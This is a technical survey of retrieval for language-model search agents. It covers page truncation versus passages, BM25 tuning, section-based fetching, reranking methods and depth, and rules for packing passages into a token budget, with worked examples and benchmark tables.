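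The results for GLM-4.7-Flash are consistent with that interpretation. Its context window is 202,752 tokens, about 50% larger than gpt-oss-20b's, and its completion rate with the neural search methods was 88% to 91% for either retrieval unit. Using passages improved its results by only 1.8 points with SPLADE-v3, 3.4 with ColBERTv2 and 0.1 with RepLLaMA.

Using recall to choose between whole pages and passages would have led to the wrong choice here. SPLADE-v3 found 62.8% of the evidence documents when it searched whole pages and 54.5% when it searched passages, no doubt partly because several of the five passages can come from one page. Recall also doesn't account for the text that truncation removes.

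When search results were truncated, a tool for opening full pages raised accuracy by 3.4 to 5.7 points for gpt-oss-20b and by 6.7 to 10.5 points for GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM-4.7-Flash opened up to 5.3 pages per question, while gpt-oss-20b opened at most 1.8. When search results were passages, adding the same tool lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the tool was redundant because passages already give access to every part of a page. But redundancy alone should not lower accuracy. A more direct explanation is that full pages used up the context window, and completion rates fell by 9 to 11 points. With BM25, accuracy on finished questions rose slightly, from 59% to 62%.

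Without a reranker, the best setup therefore differed between the agents. gpt-oss-20b did best with BM25 on passages, at 57.2% accuracy. GLM-4.7-Flash did best with truncated pages from ColBERTv2 and full pages on request, at 53.5%, compared with 46.6% for its best run on passages. Meng and colleagues tried rerankers only on passages, where reranking improved accuracy (to 68.9% at best for gpt-oss-20b), so these figures don't show whether passages or pages suit GLM-4.7-Flash better with a reranker. Larger windows leave more room for full pages, so current models may well gain more from opening them, but the evidence for this is thin because the two agents differ in much besides their windows.

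### Why keyword search looked so weak

With the same agent, BM25 scored 57.2% on passages and 25.9% on truncated pages. Most of this gap came from the setting that controls how BM25 treats long pages. Truncation itself explains little of it, because no other search method lost more than five points when pages were truncated.

Leaving aside the weight for a word's rarity, a word that occurs $f$ times on a page of length $L$ adds

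$$\frac{f}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,L/\bar{L}\right)}$$

to the page's score, where $\bar{L}$ is the average length. Suppose that a page ten times the average length uses a query word ten times, and that a page half the average length uses it once. The short page uses the word twice as densely. Under the common defaults, $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, the long page gets 0.71 and the short one 0.58. With $k_1 = 10$ and $b = 1$, the long page gets 0.09 and the short one 0.17, so the order reverses. The defaults do little damage on passages, which are all about the same length, but on whole web pages they favour very long ones.

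Meng and colleagues tried several remedies with the gpt-oss-20b agent, always showing it the first 512 tokens of each page.

| BM25 setting | Text indexed | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = 0.9$, $b = 0.4$ | whole page | 36.6% | 25.9% |
| $k_1 = 3.8$, $b = 0.87$ | whole page | 60.1% | 44.3% |
| $k_1 = 10$, $b = 1$ | whole page | 64.7% | 50.6% |
| $k_1 = 0.9$, $b = 0.4$ | first 512 tokens | 64.2% | 51.3% |

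Indexing only the opening of each page crudely solves the problem by making the pages nearly equal in length. It also makes the index and the prompt cover the same text, which could have helped too. This seems to have mattered little, since the whole-page index with $k_1 = 10$ had the same recall and did almost as well.

The defaults distorted earlier comparisons. Chen and colleagues used them on whole pages when they reported that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, so part of that gap must reflect the setting. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, the embedding model beat BM25 by 16 points on truncated pages under the defaults, but lost by 8 or 9 points after either of the two better fixes. The tuned values overstate BM25's performance somewhat, because Meng and colleagues picked them on the test questions. The 3.8 and 0.87 setting doesn't have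 this problem because it came from another collection, and BM25 still scored slightly higher with it, 44.3% to 42.1%.

### When a passage is too little

A passage can contain a fact without showing what kind of page it comes from, which matters when the user wants to find a page. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan et al., 2025) tested six search systems on 663 deliberately vague requests. Each request listed three things that a page mentions, with names replaced by words like "someone", and asked for the one page that mentions all three. For example, one clue for a news article about proteins from a 24-million-year-old rhino fossil was that scientists had extracted proteins from some ancient material.

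Many pages match a single clue, so an agent has to check all three clues against the same page. Search-R1, an open-source agent, splits each page in its results and passes on only the pieces that overlap with the search engine's snippet. Wang and colleagues found cases where the right page was in the results but the agent didn't choose it, and they saw similar cases in the intermediate steps of Perplexity's Sonar. They blame the missing parts of the page. The clues in the hardest requests came from an article's least central claims, and one snippet is unlikely to cover them all.

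These observations come from logs, and Wang and colleagues didn't count the cases or rerun Search-R1 with full pages. Search-R1's overall accuracy (30.8%) was also close to that of DeepResearcher, another open agent (32.9%). The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't contradict the findings of Meng and colleagues, whose questions had short factual answers that fit in a passage. Answering a request such as "find the report that covers both the collapse and the replacement" requires at least some view of the whole page.

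### Fetching sections

Sections keep more of a page's organisation than passages do and take up less of the context window than whole pages. Wang, Chen and colleagues built Sieve, a search tool based on sections, in August 2026 (*Search, Inspect, Fetch*). An agent using Sieve begins with a query that can set conditions on parts of a page. For example, the query might require "heatwave plan" in the title, "school closure" in a section and a date after 2020, and exclude pages with "workplace safety" in the title. Sieve discards pages that fail these conditions and ranks the rest using a combination of BM25 and embedding search.

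The agent then sees up to five result cards, each with the page's title, its section headings and a 25-word snippet chosen to match the query. The agent names a section, and the tool returns only that section. If no page meets the agent's conditions, Sieve relaxes them. This happened in 37% to 54% of searches, so the agents often wrote conditions that were too strict. Removing the fallback lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 6.4 points.

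The main tests used Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for this kind of search. The table compares Sieve with the most accurate agent that opened whole pages and with an agent that fetched sections from the same mixture of rankings but without the conditions. Token counts are averages per question.

| Test | Whole pages | Sections, no conditions | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.7%, 20,000 tokens | 40.5%, 14,000 | 45.3%, 14,000 |
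| MuSiQue | 26.1%, 43,000 | 24.6%, 23,000 | 29.2%, 21,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 36.5%, 58,000 | 34.9%, 35,000 | 37.2%, 46,000 |

Sieve was more accurate by 1.6, 3.1 and 0.7 points and used 30.4%, 50.6% and 20.7% fewer tokens, respectively. The 0.7-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus is about six questions, too few to count as an improvement, so the only benefit there was using fewer tokens.

Fetching sections saved tokens, but by itself it usually made the answers worse. Wang and colleagues tested it with three rankings on three tests, and accuracy fell in six of the nine comparisons, by as much as 6.4 points. Adding the search conditions then improved accuracy in all nine. Removing the 25-word snippets from the results lowered Sieve's accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, presumably because a heading such as "Later history" gives little sign of whether the section names an engineer.

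An agent also did better when it chose which pages to read. On BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 search, it used 142,000 tokens per question and answered 13.6% correctly when searches automatically returned full pages. When it picked the pages itself, it used 68,000 tokens per question and answered 34.7% correctly.

Sieve depends on pages having usable sections. Wikipedia articles have them, but BrowseComp-Plus doesn't mark sections, so Wang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model propose headings and boundaries for the whole collection. The token savings don't account for this one-time step. Sieve's advantage largely carried over to two other agent models. Across all three models, it used less text in eight of nine comparisons and was more accurate in seven.

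### Letting a model do the cutting

A system can also have a model read the whole page outside the main prompt and keep only the useful parts. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as sorting a list or upvoting a post. A smaller model first picks the lines relevant to the task from a text outline of the page, and the agent then works from those lines.

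With GPT-4.1 as the agent, truncating the input to 5,000 tokens cut the success rate from 53.6% to 44.5% on WorkArena, a test of office tasks, and from 36.5% to 29.1% on WebArena, a broader test. When GPT-5-mini chose which lines to keep, the agent succeeded on 53.2% of WorkArena tasks and 39.6% of WebArena tasks. GPT-5-mini also removed more of the average WorkArena page than truncation did, 61% compared with 44%.

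The results depend on the selecting model and its instructions. Qwen3-8B removed about as much as GPT-5-mini but lowered the WorkArena score to 43.9%, slightly below the score with plain truncation. Kerboua and colleagues got the best results by telling the model to keep a line when in doubt. Because the smaller model still reads the whole page, the total cost on WorkArena fell by only about 30%.

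In a related method built into Anthropic's tools, Claude writes a short program that filters a page before the text enters the context window. Willison (2026) noted its release on 17 February 2026. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, the open-web test from which BrowseComp-Plus derives, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33.3% to 46.6%. Filtering used 24% fewer input tokens over two tests. The comparison is with unfiltered results, so it doesn't show whether writing a program for each page works better than cutting pages to passages or sections.

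### Limits in the main providers' tools

Developers who use a provider's own search tool are subject to its limits, which can be much smaller than the model's context window. According to OpenAI's web search documentation, the search context is limited to 128,000 tokens even for models with larger windows, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose window is about eight times that size. A separate default cap limits the total text that searches return during a run. Developers can remove this cap, but doing so doesn't enlarge the search context. Another setting, which can be low, medium or high, controls how much text from the results reaches the model but doesn't specify a number of tokens.

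OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search within it to reach text that the first results left out. But a model must first infer that something is missing, and the documentation doesn't describe any notice to the model when a cap has shortened its results.

Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages returns the full text unless the developer sets a maximum. According to *Web fetch 工具*, the current Chinese edition of its documentation, the tool truncates text beyond that maximum. The listed parts of a result are the address, the content and the time of retrieval, with no field to mark a shortened page, so Claude has to infer from the text itself that a page was cut. The maximum doesn't apply to PDFs, and Claude receives an error if a PDF is too large.

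The older English edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives sizes of about 2,500 tokens for an ordinary web page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. A low token maximum can cut all the useful text. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the independent tester rhyannonjoy set the maximum to 5,000 tokens and fetched a software tutorial. The text stopped in the middle of a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. Stripping menus and page code before truncation would have left more room for the tutorial. Claude estimated that a plain-text version of one documentation page was 60% to 65% shorter than the web version.

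Anthropic's newer search tools reduce the need for such a maximum by filtering search results. According to Anthropic's web search documentation, versions from February 2026 on run searches through Claude's filtering code unless the developer turns this off.

rhyannonjoy's *Methodology* lists the documented limits of Google's page-reading tool for Gemini as 20 addresses per request and 34 megabytes per address. At the four bytes per token implied by Anthropic's examples, 34 megabytes of plain text would be 8.5 million tokens, more than eight times the window of Gemini 3.7 Flash. A page can therefore meet Google's size limit and still be far too long for the model. FocusAgent shows that text has been cut more simply than any of these tools do, by leaving a line in the text that gives the number of lines removed.

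## Ranking candidates so that the answer falls above the cut-off

A search returns more candidates than the prompt can hold, however short the system makes them. For the answer to reach the reader, the search has to retrieve it and the ranking has to put it above the cut-off. Its chance of getting there is a product:

$$P(\text{in prompt}) = \underbrace{P(\text{retrieved})}_{\text{recall } R} \times \underbrace{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{retrieved})}_{\text{survival } S}$$

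If a system retrieves the answer for 80% of questions and ranks half of those answers above the cut-off, the answer reaches the model for 40% of questions. Raising either rate by a quarter, recall to 100% or the share ranked above the cut-off to 62.5%, brings that to 50%. Equal relative gains in recall and ranking therefore help equally, but a gain of one percentage point helps more in whichever rate is lower. Here, one more point in the share ranked above the cut-off adds 0.8 points to the result, while one more point of recall adds 0.5.

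The two factors are linked. Taking 1,000 candidates instead of 100 can only raise recall, but the prompt still has room for only a few, so survival usually falls. This problem is older than large context windows. *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (2021) reported high answer recall in 5,000 retrieved documents but much lower recall in the five or ten that the reader processed.

### What reordering could gain on BrowseComp-Plus

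Chen and colleagues measured how many gold documents Qwen3-Embed-8B finds at three depths with the whole question as the query. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming the reader model receives the top five results in their original order.

| Candidates | Gold recall | Survival | Gold documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5% | 100% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 55.8% | 33% | 18.5% |
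| 1,000 | 83.5% | 22% | 18.5% |

Finding more documents below rank 5 gains nothing if the reader gets five and nothing changes their order. A perfect reranker working on 100 candidates could raise the share in the prompt from 18.5% to almost 55.8%, three times as much. (The exact limit is slightly lower if some questions have more than five gold documents.)

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 multiplies recall by 1.5, so it helps only if the share of retrieved gold documents that the reranker keeps above the cut-off stays above two thirds of its earlier value. For example, a reranker that keeps 80% of the gold documents among 100 candidates places 44.6% of all gold documents above the cut-off. With 1,000 candidates, it would have to keep at least 53.5% of the retrieved gold documents to match that.

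These percentages are shares of gold documents, not of questions. A question has 2.9 gold documents on average. If one of three is in the top five, recall for that question is 33%, even though that one document may be enough to answer it. The share of questions with at least one gold document in the prompt can therefore be well above 18.5%.

### Scoring candidates one at a time

A cross-encoder is a model that scores one candidate at a time. The program gives it the question and the candidate as a single text, with a separator between them. At each layer, the network can update its representation of every token using all the others, so it can relate "designed" and "replaced" in the Tay question to the bridge that a passage describes. A final step turns the result into a single score, and the program sorts the candidates by score.

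The score depends on both the question and the passage, so the system can't compute it before the question arrives. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), each pair requires one full pass through the network. A hundred candidates therefore require a hundred passes, although these can run in parallel. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) lists prices for two commercial rerankers on 1,000 questions with up to 100 short passages each: $0.45 for Voyage Rerank 3 and $2.50 for Cohere Rerank 4 Pro. Both had median response times of well under a second.

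A general model can do the same job if the program sends it a yes/no question about whether a passage is relevant and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Since September 2026, several companies have sold decision models, which return a probability for such questions and generate no text. Gruber compared 19 of them with nine dedicated rerankers on 35 test sets. With one yes/no question per passage, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 reached an average nDCG@10 of 0.540, level with the two commercial rerankers above, at 25% to 45% of their cost. The original search order scored 0.426.

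### Late interaction

ColBERT, the best-known late-interaction model, processes the question and the document separately, like an embedding model, but keeps one vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. For each question token $q_i$, the program finds the most similar document token $d_j$, and it adds up these best matches:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

With invented similarities for three words of the Tay question, the calculation looks like this:

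| Question word | Best match in the passage on Barlow | Best match in the article on Bouch |
|---|---|---|
| designed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Tay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| replaced | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The article on Bouch matches "designed" slightly better but has no close match for "replaced". Encoding each text as a single vector could obscure this difference. However, ColBERT encodes the question and the document separately and compares them only when computing the final score, so its representation of a passage can't depend on the question, as a cross-encoder's can.

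Computing the document vectors in advance makes scoring fast, but the vectors take up a lot of storage. Meng and colleagues' collection of 2.8 million passages would need about 776 million vectors. With 128 numbers per vector, a common size for ColBERT, and two bytes per number, they would take up roughly 200 gigabytes before compression. Storing one vector of 4,096 numbers for each passage instead would take 23 gigabytes.

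### Ordering a whole list

A listwise reranker is a language model that receives the question with a numbered list of candidates and writes out the numbers in order of relevance. This lets it compare candidates directly. Long lists may not fit in its input, so programs often work through them in overlapping windows. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, used a window of 20 candidates that moves up the list 10 places at a time.

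With 50 candidates, the model usually works from the bottom up, sorting ranks 31 to 50 first, then 21 to 40, 11 to 30 and finally 1 to 20. A document at rank 50 has to finish in the upper half of three successive windows before it can compete for the top. The four windows contain 80 texts in all, so the model reads each candidate 1.6 times on average. A list of 100 candidates requires nine windows containing 180 texts.

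The model may also return an unusable list. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues used the same window sizes with GPT-4o-mini in *Drowning in Documents* (2024). The highest failure rates were usually around 10% of calls, but the rate reached 19% on a set of questions about company filings. Nearly all the failures they inspected occurred when the model rated none of the candidates as relevant. The program then kept the original order for that window.

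Listwise reranking can be expensive. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents*, Apparaju and Gupta (2026) reported that setups that reranked 100 candidates with Gemini 2.5 models cost 2.1 to 17 cents per question ($21 to $170 per 1,000) and took 20 to 79 seconds per question. The texts differed from Gruber's and the models are no longer current, but the difference from a cross-encoder is large.

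Decision models are a cheaper way to rank the whole list. The program sends the model one multiple-choice question, "Which passage is the most relevant to the query?", and sorts the candidates by the probability of each option. Some models rely heavily on the order of the candidates. When Gruber shuffled the candidates for SciFact, a test built on scientific claims, the score of Drex Max v1.1 from the vendor Nace fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while that of Google's Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. Gruber argues that this does no harm in a search pipeline, because the first search has already sorted the candidates. But part of the score then comes from the first search, and an answer it ranked 90th may be at a disadvantage.

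### Combining rankings

Two rankings of the same candidates often make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Adding up the scores makes little sense when one method gives a passage 14 and another gives it 0.7 on a different scale. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only positions:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_r \frac{w_r}{k + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

Here $\text{rank}_r(d)$ is the position of document $d$ in ranking $r$, $w_r$ is the weight of that ranking, and $k$ is a constant, usually 60. Suppose both weights are 1, document A ranks 1st and 40th, and document B ranks 5th and 6th. A scores $1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026$ and B scores $1/65 + 1/66 = 0.031$, so B ranks higher. If $k$ were 0, A would score much higher than B. A large $k$ favours documents that both rankings place fairly high over those that only one ranking places first.

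The calculation takes almost no time, and many systems also use it earlier, to merge keyword and embedding results into one list of candidates. The improvement to a final ranking can be small. Derehag and colleagues fused a cross-encoder, weighted 0.7, with ColBERT, weighted 0.3. Together the two models recovered 92.2% of the gold passages, compared with 87.4% and 84.4% separately. Derehag and colleagues credit fusion with 1.2 points of accuracy, but in their step-by-step results fusion adds 0.5 points, or about eight of their 1,540 questions, and a later change of cross-encoder adds the other 0.7. Adding a third ranking made the results worse.

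### Reranking 10, 20 and 50 candidates

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin tested reranking on BrowseComp-Plus with a single search per question. Qwen3-Embed-8B retrieved the candidates, and the program cut each page to 512 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b reranked the candidates at low or medium reasoning effort. The table gives the range over these four combinations of model and effort. Recall covers all evidence documents, not only the gold ones.

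| Candidates reranked | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.91% | 20.77% |
| 10 | 18.48% to 19.69% | 20.77% |
| 20 | 22.54% to 25.13% | 25.09% to 26.70% |
| 50 | 25.42% to 32.17% | 28.41% to 34.40% |

Reranking ten candidates can't change recall@10, so the most that recall@5 could reach was 20.77%. The best setup covered 82% of the distance.

With gpt-oss-120b as the reranker, reranking 50 candidates more than doubled recall@5. Recall@5 is the product of the candidate pool's recall and survival, the share of the evidence documents in the pool that the reranker keeps. With ten candidates, the best reranker kept 95% of these documents. With 50, it kept between 67% and 94%, limits that follow from the reranker's own recall@10 of 34.40% and the 47.7% recall that Chen and colleagues found at 100 candidates. Survival fell, but the pool's recall rose by at least 66%, which more than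 made up for the loss.

The number of candidates mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest setup with 20 candidates beat the strongest with 10, and the weakest with 50 narrowly beat the strongest with 20. But the gap between the weakest and strongest setups grew from 1.2 points with 10 candidates to 6.8 with 50, so a better model helps more on a longer list.

### The gains in SmartSearch

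Derehag and colleagues measured how reranking affects answers rather than recall. The search step in their system, SmartSearch, returned the gold evidence in almost no useful order, so a reranker had a lot to improve. They changed the pipeline one step at a time on LoCoMo.

| Change | Accuracy | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 76.8% | 1,547 |
| MiniLM cross-encoder, 33 million parameters | 84.7% | 1,547 |
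| New instructions for the reader | 86.4% | 1,691 |
| bge-base, 278 million parameters | 88.6% | 3,203 |
| bge-large, 560 million parameters | 90.7% | 3,192 |
| ColBERT added by rank fusion | 91.2% | 3,196 |
| mxbai-large in place of bge-large | 91.9% | 3,141 |

The rise from 76.8% to 84.7% is the clearest evidence for reranking, because the amount of text stayed the same and only its selection changed. A small, old cross-encoder that runs on an ordinary processor produced this 7.9-point gain, more than half of the total improvement of 15.1 points.

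The step to bge-base is harder to interpret because the prompt also nearly doubled in length. In a separate test with a fixed budget, Derehag and colleagues attributed 63% of the gain to the better model and 37% to the additional text. They reported a gain of 3.9 points, but 1.7 of those came from the new instructions. If the same split holds for the remaining 2.2 points, the better model added about 1.4. The later steps used nearly equal amounts of text and together added 3.3 points.

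Larger models did not reliably rank passages better. With 62 passages kept, mxbai-base (184 million parameters) recovered 89.0% of the gold passages, while bge-large, which is three times as big, recovered 87.4%.

These gains probably exceed what a typical system would see, because a good embedding search returns its candidates in a much better order.

### What a reranker cannot repair

A reranker cannot recover a document that the search never retrieved. BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to the right documents requires reasoning, includes two sets based on mathematical theorems. Gruber found that BM25's top 100 results contained a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of the questions in these sets. Perplexity's Decider v1.3, the best reranker on BRIGHT as a whole, had nDCG@10 scores of only 0.14 and 0.12 on them.

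In such cases, it is better to improve the query. Apparaju and Gupta had the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite expand each BRIGHT question with related terms before a BM25 search. This raised nDCG@10 from 14.5 to 28.9 on a scale of 100, for less than a fifth of a cent per question. Using the much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expansion added only 1.1 points. The stronger model made more difference in reranking. With 100 candidates from expanded queries, the score was 36.5 with Flash-Lite and 41.2 with Pro.

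Gruber also measured how much rerankers hurt the ranking when they read too little of each document, using German texts with a median length of about 8,400 tokens in which the answer could be anywhere. Qwen3-Embed-8B, which read up to 30,000 tokens of each text, scored 0.550 without reranking. All 31 reranking systems made its ranking worse when they read only the first 1,024 tokens, but 23 of them made it significantly better when they read 8,192. Cohere Rerank 4 Pro scored 0.479 with the shorter input and 0.639 with the longer one. A reranker with a short input limit should therefore score passages instead of whole documents, or be left out if the first search already covers the whole document.

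Reranking also fails to improve results on some collections for other reasons. On Touché-2020, a set of questions on controversial subjects, no system in Gruber's study ranked results as well as the original BM25 order.

### Why a longer list can make the ranking worse

Scoring more candidates does not always help. In 2024, Jacob and colleagues tested five rerankers, most or all of them cross-encoders, on eight datasets with up to 5,000 candidates. Reranking fewer than 100 candidates usually improved recall@10. Beyond that, recall fell, often below the level of the embedding search that had supplied the candidates. Jacob and colleagues called the drop dramatic in the November 2024 version of the paper, but in the abstract of the July 2025 revision they described a gradual decline that can end below the starting quality.

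Some of the reranker's errors were bizarre. For a claim about how a compound binds to two human ion channels, the embedding search ranked the right paper first. The reranker moved that paper down to 35th and moved a trial of exercise for older people up from below 3,600th to third.

Rare errors of this kind can add up as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that each irrelevant candidate independently has a 0.2% chance of outscoring the gold document. Among 100 candidates, an average of 0.2 will outscore it, and it almost always stays in the top five. Among 1,000, an average of two will, and it stays in the top five 95% of the time. Among 5,000, the average is ten, and it stays in the top five only 3% of the time. In practice, candidates further down the list should be easier to reject, so the error rate should fall with depth. The results of Jacob and colleagues suggest that for these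 rerankers it didn't fall fast enough to offset the larger number of candidates.

An important exception was three business datasets, where reranking BM25 results always helped and seemed to help more as the list grew. But the embedding models were nearly twice as effective as BM25 on these datasets, so reranking a few embedding results would still have been better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a listwise reranker, was also more robust than the cross-encoders.

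Later work mostly supports a distinction between strong and weak rerankers. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a MiniLM cross-encoder did worse with 100 candidates than with ten. Apparaju and Gupta, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original BRIGHT, found that nDCG@10 rose at each step from ten to 100 candidates, by about 20% in total. *RidgeRank* (2026) tested several methods on visual documents, where the search alone had an nDCG@5 of 60.9. Increasing the number of candidates from five to 100 raised the score from 60.8 to 62.1 for Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B and from 63.7 to 70.2 for one version of RidgeRank. These tests stop at 100 candidates, so they don't show whether today's best rerankers would still get worse at 5,000.

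### Relevance and usefulness

Most rerankers learn to predict whether a document is relevant to a query, not whether it helps a reader answer it, so a distractor such as the article on Thomas Bouch can score highly.

Documents that are each useful can also make a poor set. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the query "how to treat depression". All the retrieved documents are relevant, but two repeat the same information on psychotherapy, one of these comes from an unreliable source, and none covers self-regulation. Scoring each document in isolation can't reveal the repetition or the missing topic.

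Liu and colleagues trained a reranker to select a set of documents from 30 candidates, rewarding it for covering the subject, avoiding repetition and using reliable sources. On four tests of long research answers it averaged 60.1, compared with 57.5 for the next best method, which was also trained to help a reader. The new reranker chooses how many documents to return, while the standard relevance rerankers always returned five, so differences in score between them could reflect the number of documents as well as which ones were chosen.

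Relevance scores are also weak when a passage supports an answer only by inference. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tested five rerankers on such passages and found only marginal improvements over the search order. One of them, MonoT5, performed worse after fine-tuning on the task.

Having the reranker reason at length before it scores does not reliably improve ranking. According to *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, rerankers trained to write out their reasoning consistently did worse than versions that answered directly. Reasoning made models that score one document at a time more likely to accept irrelevant ones, which is harmful when most candidates are irrelevant. Apparaju and Gupta found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode improved results by only 0.6 points, while costing 20% more and taking 40% longer. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiment, however, raising gpt-oss-20b's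 reasoning effort from low to medium increased its nDCG@5 by four points with 50 candidates. Reasoning may have helped there because the questions combine many clues. These results may not hold for other models.

### Choosing how many candidates to rerank

The best depth depends on the search, the reranker and the questions, so an operator should measure it on questions with known evidence. The operator records the recall of the candidate pool and the recall at the cut-off after reranking, at depths of 10, 20, 50 and 100. If pool recall has stopped rising, more depth won't help and the search needs improving. If pool recall is still rising but recall at the cut-off is not, the reranker is placing the additional evidence below the cut-off, and a stronger one may help.

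Published results give reasonable starting points for how many candidates to re-rank. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20 candidates are usually enough after a strong first search. *CoRank* (2025) found that performance levelled off at 20 candidates on a scientific literature search test, while token use kept growing. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 candidates added only eight known relevant query–document pairs and roughly doubled the cost, with no clear gain in quality. Hard questions justify more candidates, as in BrowseComp-Plus and BRIGHT, where 50 or 100 were clearly better than ten.

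A cross-encoder that reranks 100 pages by reading 512 tokens of each processes 51,200 tokens per search, 20 times as many as a reader that receives the top five. This costs about a tenth of a cent at the $0.02 per million tokens that Perplexity charges for Decider v1.3, so response time may limit the number of candidates more than price does. A listwise reranker with overlapping windows would process about 92,000 tokens for the same list and would also have to write out its rankings.

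In principle, the reranking depth could vary from one question to the next. Huo and colleagues reranked up to 1,000 results for each of 1,000 web queries and had a language model judge their relevance. For many queries, ranking quality peaked at a shallow depth, and for some, such as one about the location of a county fair, it got worse with depth. Choosing the ideal depth for each query improved ranking quality by more than 7% and cut the average depth to a fifth. Those gains are an upper limit, because they chose each depth after seeing the judgments, and picking the best of many slightly noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement.

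Predicting the right depth in advance was much harder. Huo and colleagues tried 11 standard measures of query difficulty, and the best one needed an average depth of 511 to match the quality of reranking all 1,000 candidates. Having a language model judge the first ten search results reduced this to 331, but the judgments themselves require model calls, and 331 is still far more than the 20 to 100 candidates a fixed setting would normally use.

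## Choosing which passages fill the budget

A ranked list does not settle which of its passages go into the prompt. Packing rules determine this, and they differ in whether they use a passage's rank, length, score, or overlap with passages already in the prompt.

Suppose a search for the Tay question returns three passages:

| Passage | Score | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 200 | The collapse of 1879 and the decision to build a new bridge |
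| B | 0.85 | 180 | Nearly the same as A |
| C | 0.60 | 90 | Names Barlow as the designer of the new bridge |

### Filling the prompt in rank order

The simplest rule takes a fixed number of passages. With two, the prompt contains A and B but not the answer. With three, it contains everything and uses 470 tokens. The rule ignores length, so the operator has to set the number low enough for the longest passages to fit. This wastes little space when passages are about the same length, but a lot when their lengths vary.

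Filling a token budget in rank order takes passage length into account directly. With a budget of 300 tokens, A leaves room for 100, but B needs 180. If the program stops there, the prompt contains only A. If it skips B and tries the next passage, C fits, and the reader gets Barlow's name in a prompt of 290 tokens. In long lists, though, skipping fills the leftover space with any passage short enough to fit, including barely relevant fragments. A minimum score can prevent that.

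With a budget of 400 tokens, A and B both fit and take up 380, which leaves too little room for C whether the program stops or skips. A program that skips therefore includes the answer with a budget of 300 tokens but omits it with 400.

Sorting by rank can also put pieces of the same document out of order. *From Context to EDUs* (2025) describes a simple remedy of selecting pieces by score until the budget is full, then restoring their original order.

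### Score thresholds

A threshold discards every passage that scores below a certain value, even if the budget has room for it. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 removes C, and one of 0.50 keeps all three. No threshold can keep C and remove B, because B scores higher. Thresholds can save tokens on easy questions, but they don't account for repetition between passages.

A fixed threshold is fragile because scores vary between questions and between rerankers. Derehag and colleagues set theirs relative to the best passage for each question:

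$$\tau = \alpha \cdot \max_d s(q,d)$$

Here $s(q,d)$ is the cross-encoder's score for passage $d$ on question $q$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The program takes the top 60 passages, discards those that score below $\tau$, and packs the rest into at most 4,000 words. If the best passage scores 0.90 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the threshold is 0.027, so only passages with almost no relevance go. (The formula needs positive scores. If the best score were −2, the threshold would be −0.06 and the program would discard everything.)

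The table gives the average prompt length in tokens and the share of gold evidence kept.

| Rule | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 1,458 tokens, 92.7% | 1,133 tokens, 85.0% |
| 2,000 words | 2,967, 95.8% | 2,443, 92.8% |
| 3,000 words | 4,495, 97.2% | 3,740, 95.9% |
| 4,000 words | 6,038, 97.9% | 5,043, 97.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.03$ | 2,277, 94.5% | 3,505, 96.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 1,952, 93.6% | 2,987, 95.3% |
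| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 1,458, 92.2% | 2,256, 92.8% |

On LoCoMo, the threshold has no advantage over a fixed budget. With $\alpha = 0.10$ it uses exactly as many tokens as a budget of 1,000 words and keeps slightly less evidence. On LongMemEval-S, it keeps about one percentage point more than a fixed budget of the same average size would, estimated by linear interpolation between the fixed budgets. Its main advantage is that one setting works for both short and long conversations. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it averages 2,470 tokens over the two tests and keeps at least 93.6% of the evidence on each, while a fixed budget of 2,000 words averages 2,705 tokens and keeps at least 92.8%. Some of the saving on LoCoMo must come from the limit of 60 passages, since it takes about 62 to fill 2,000 words.

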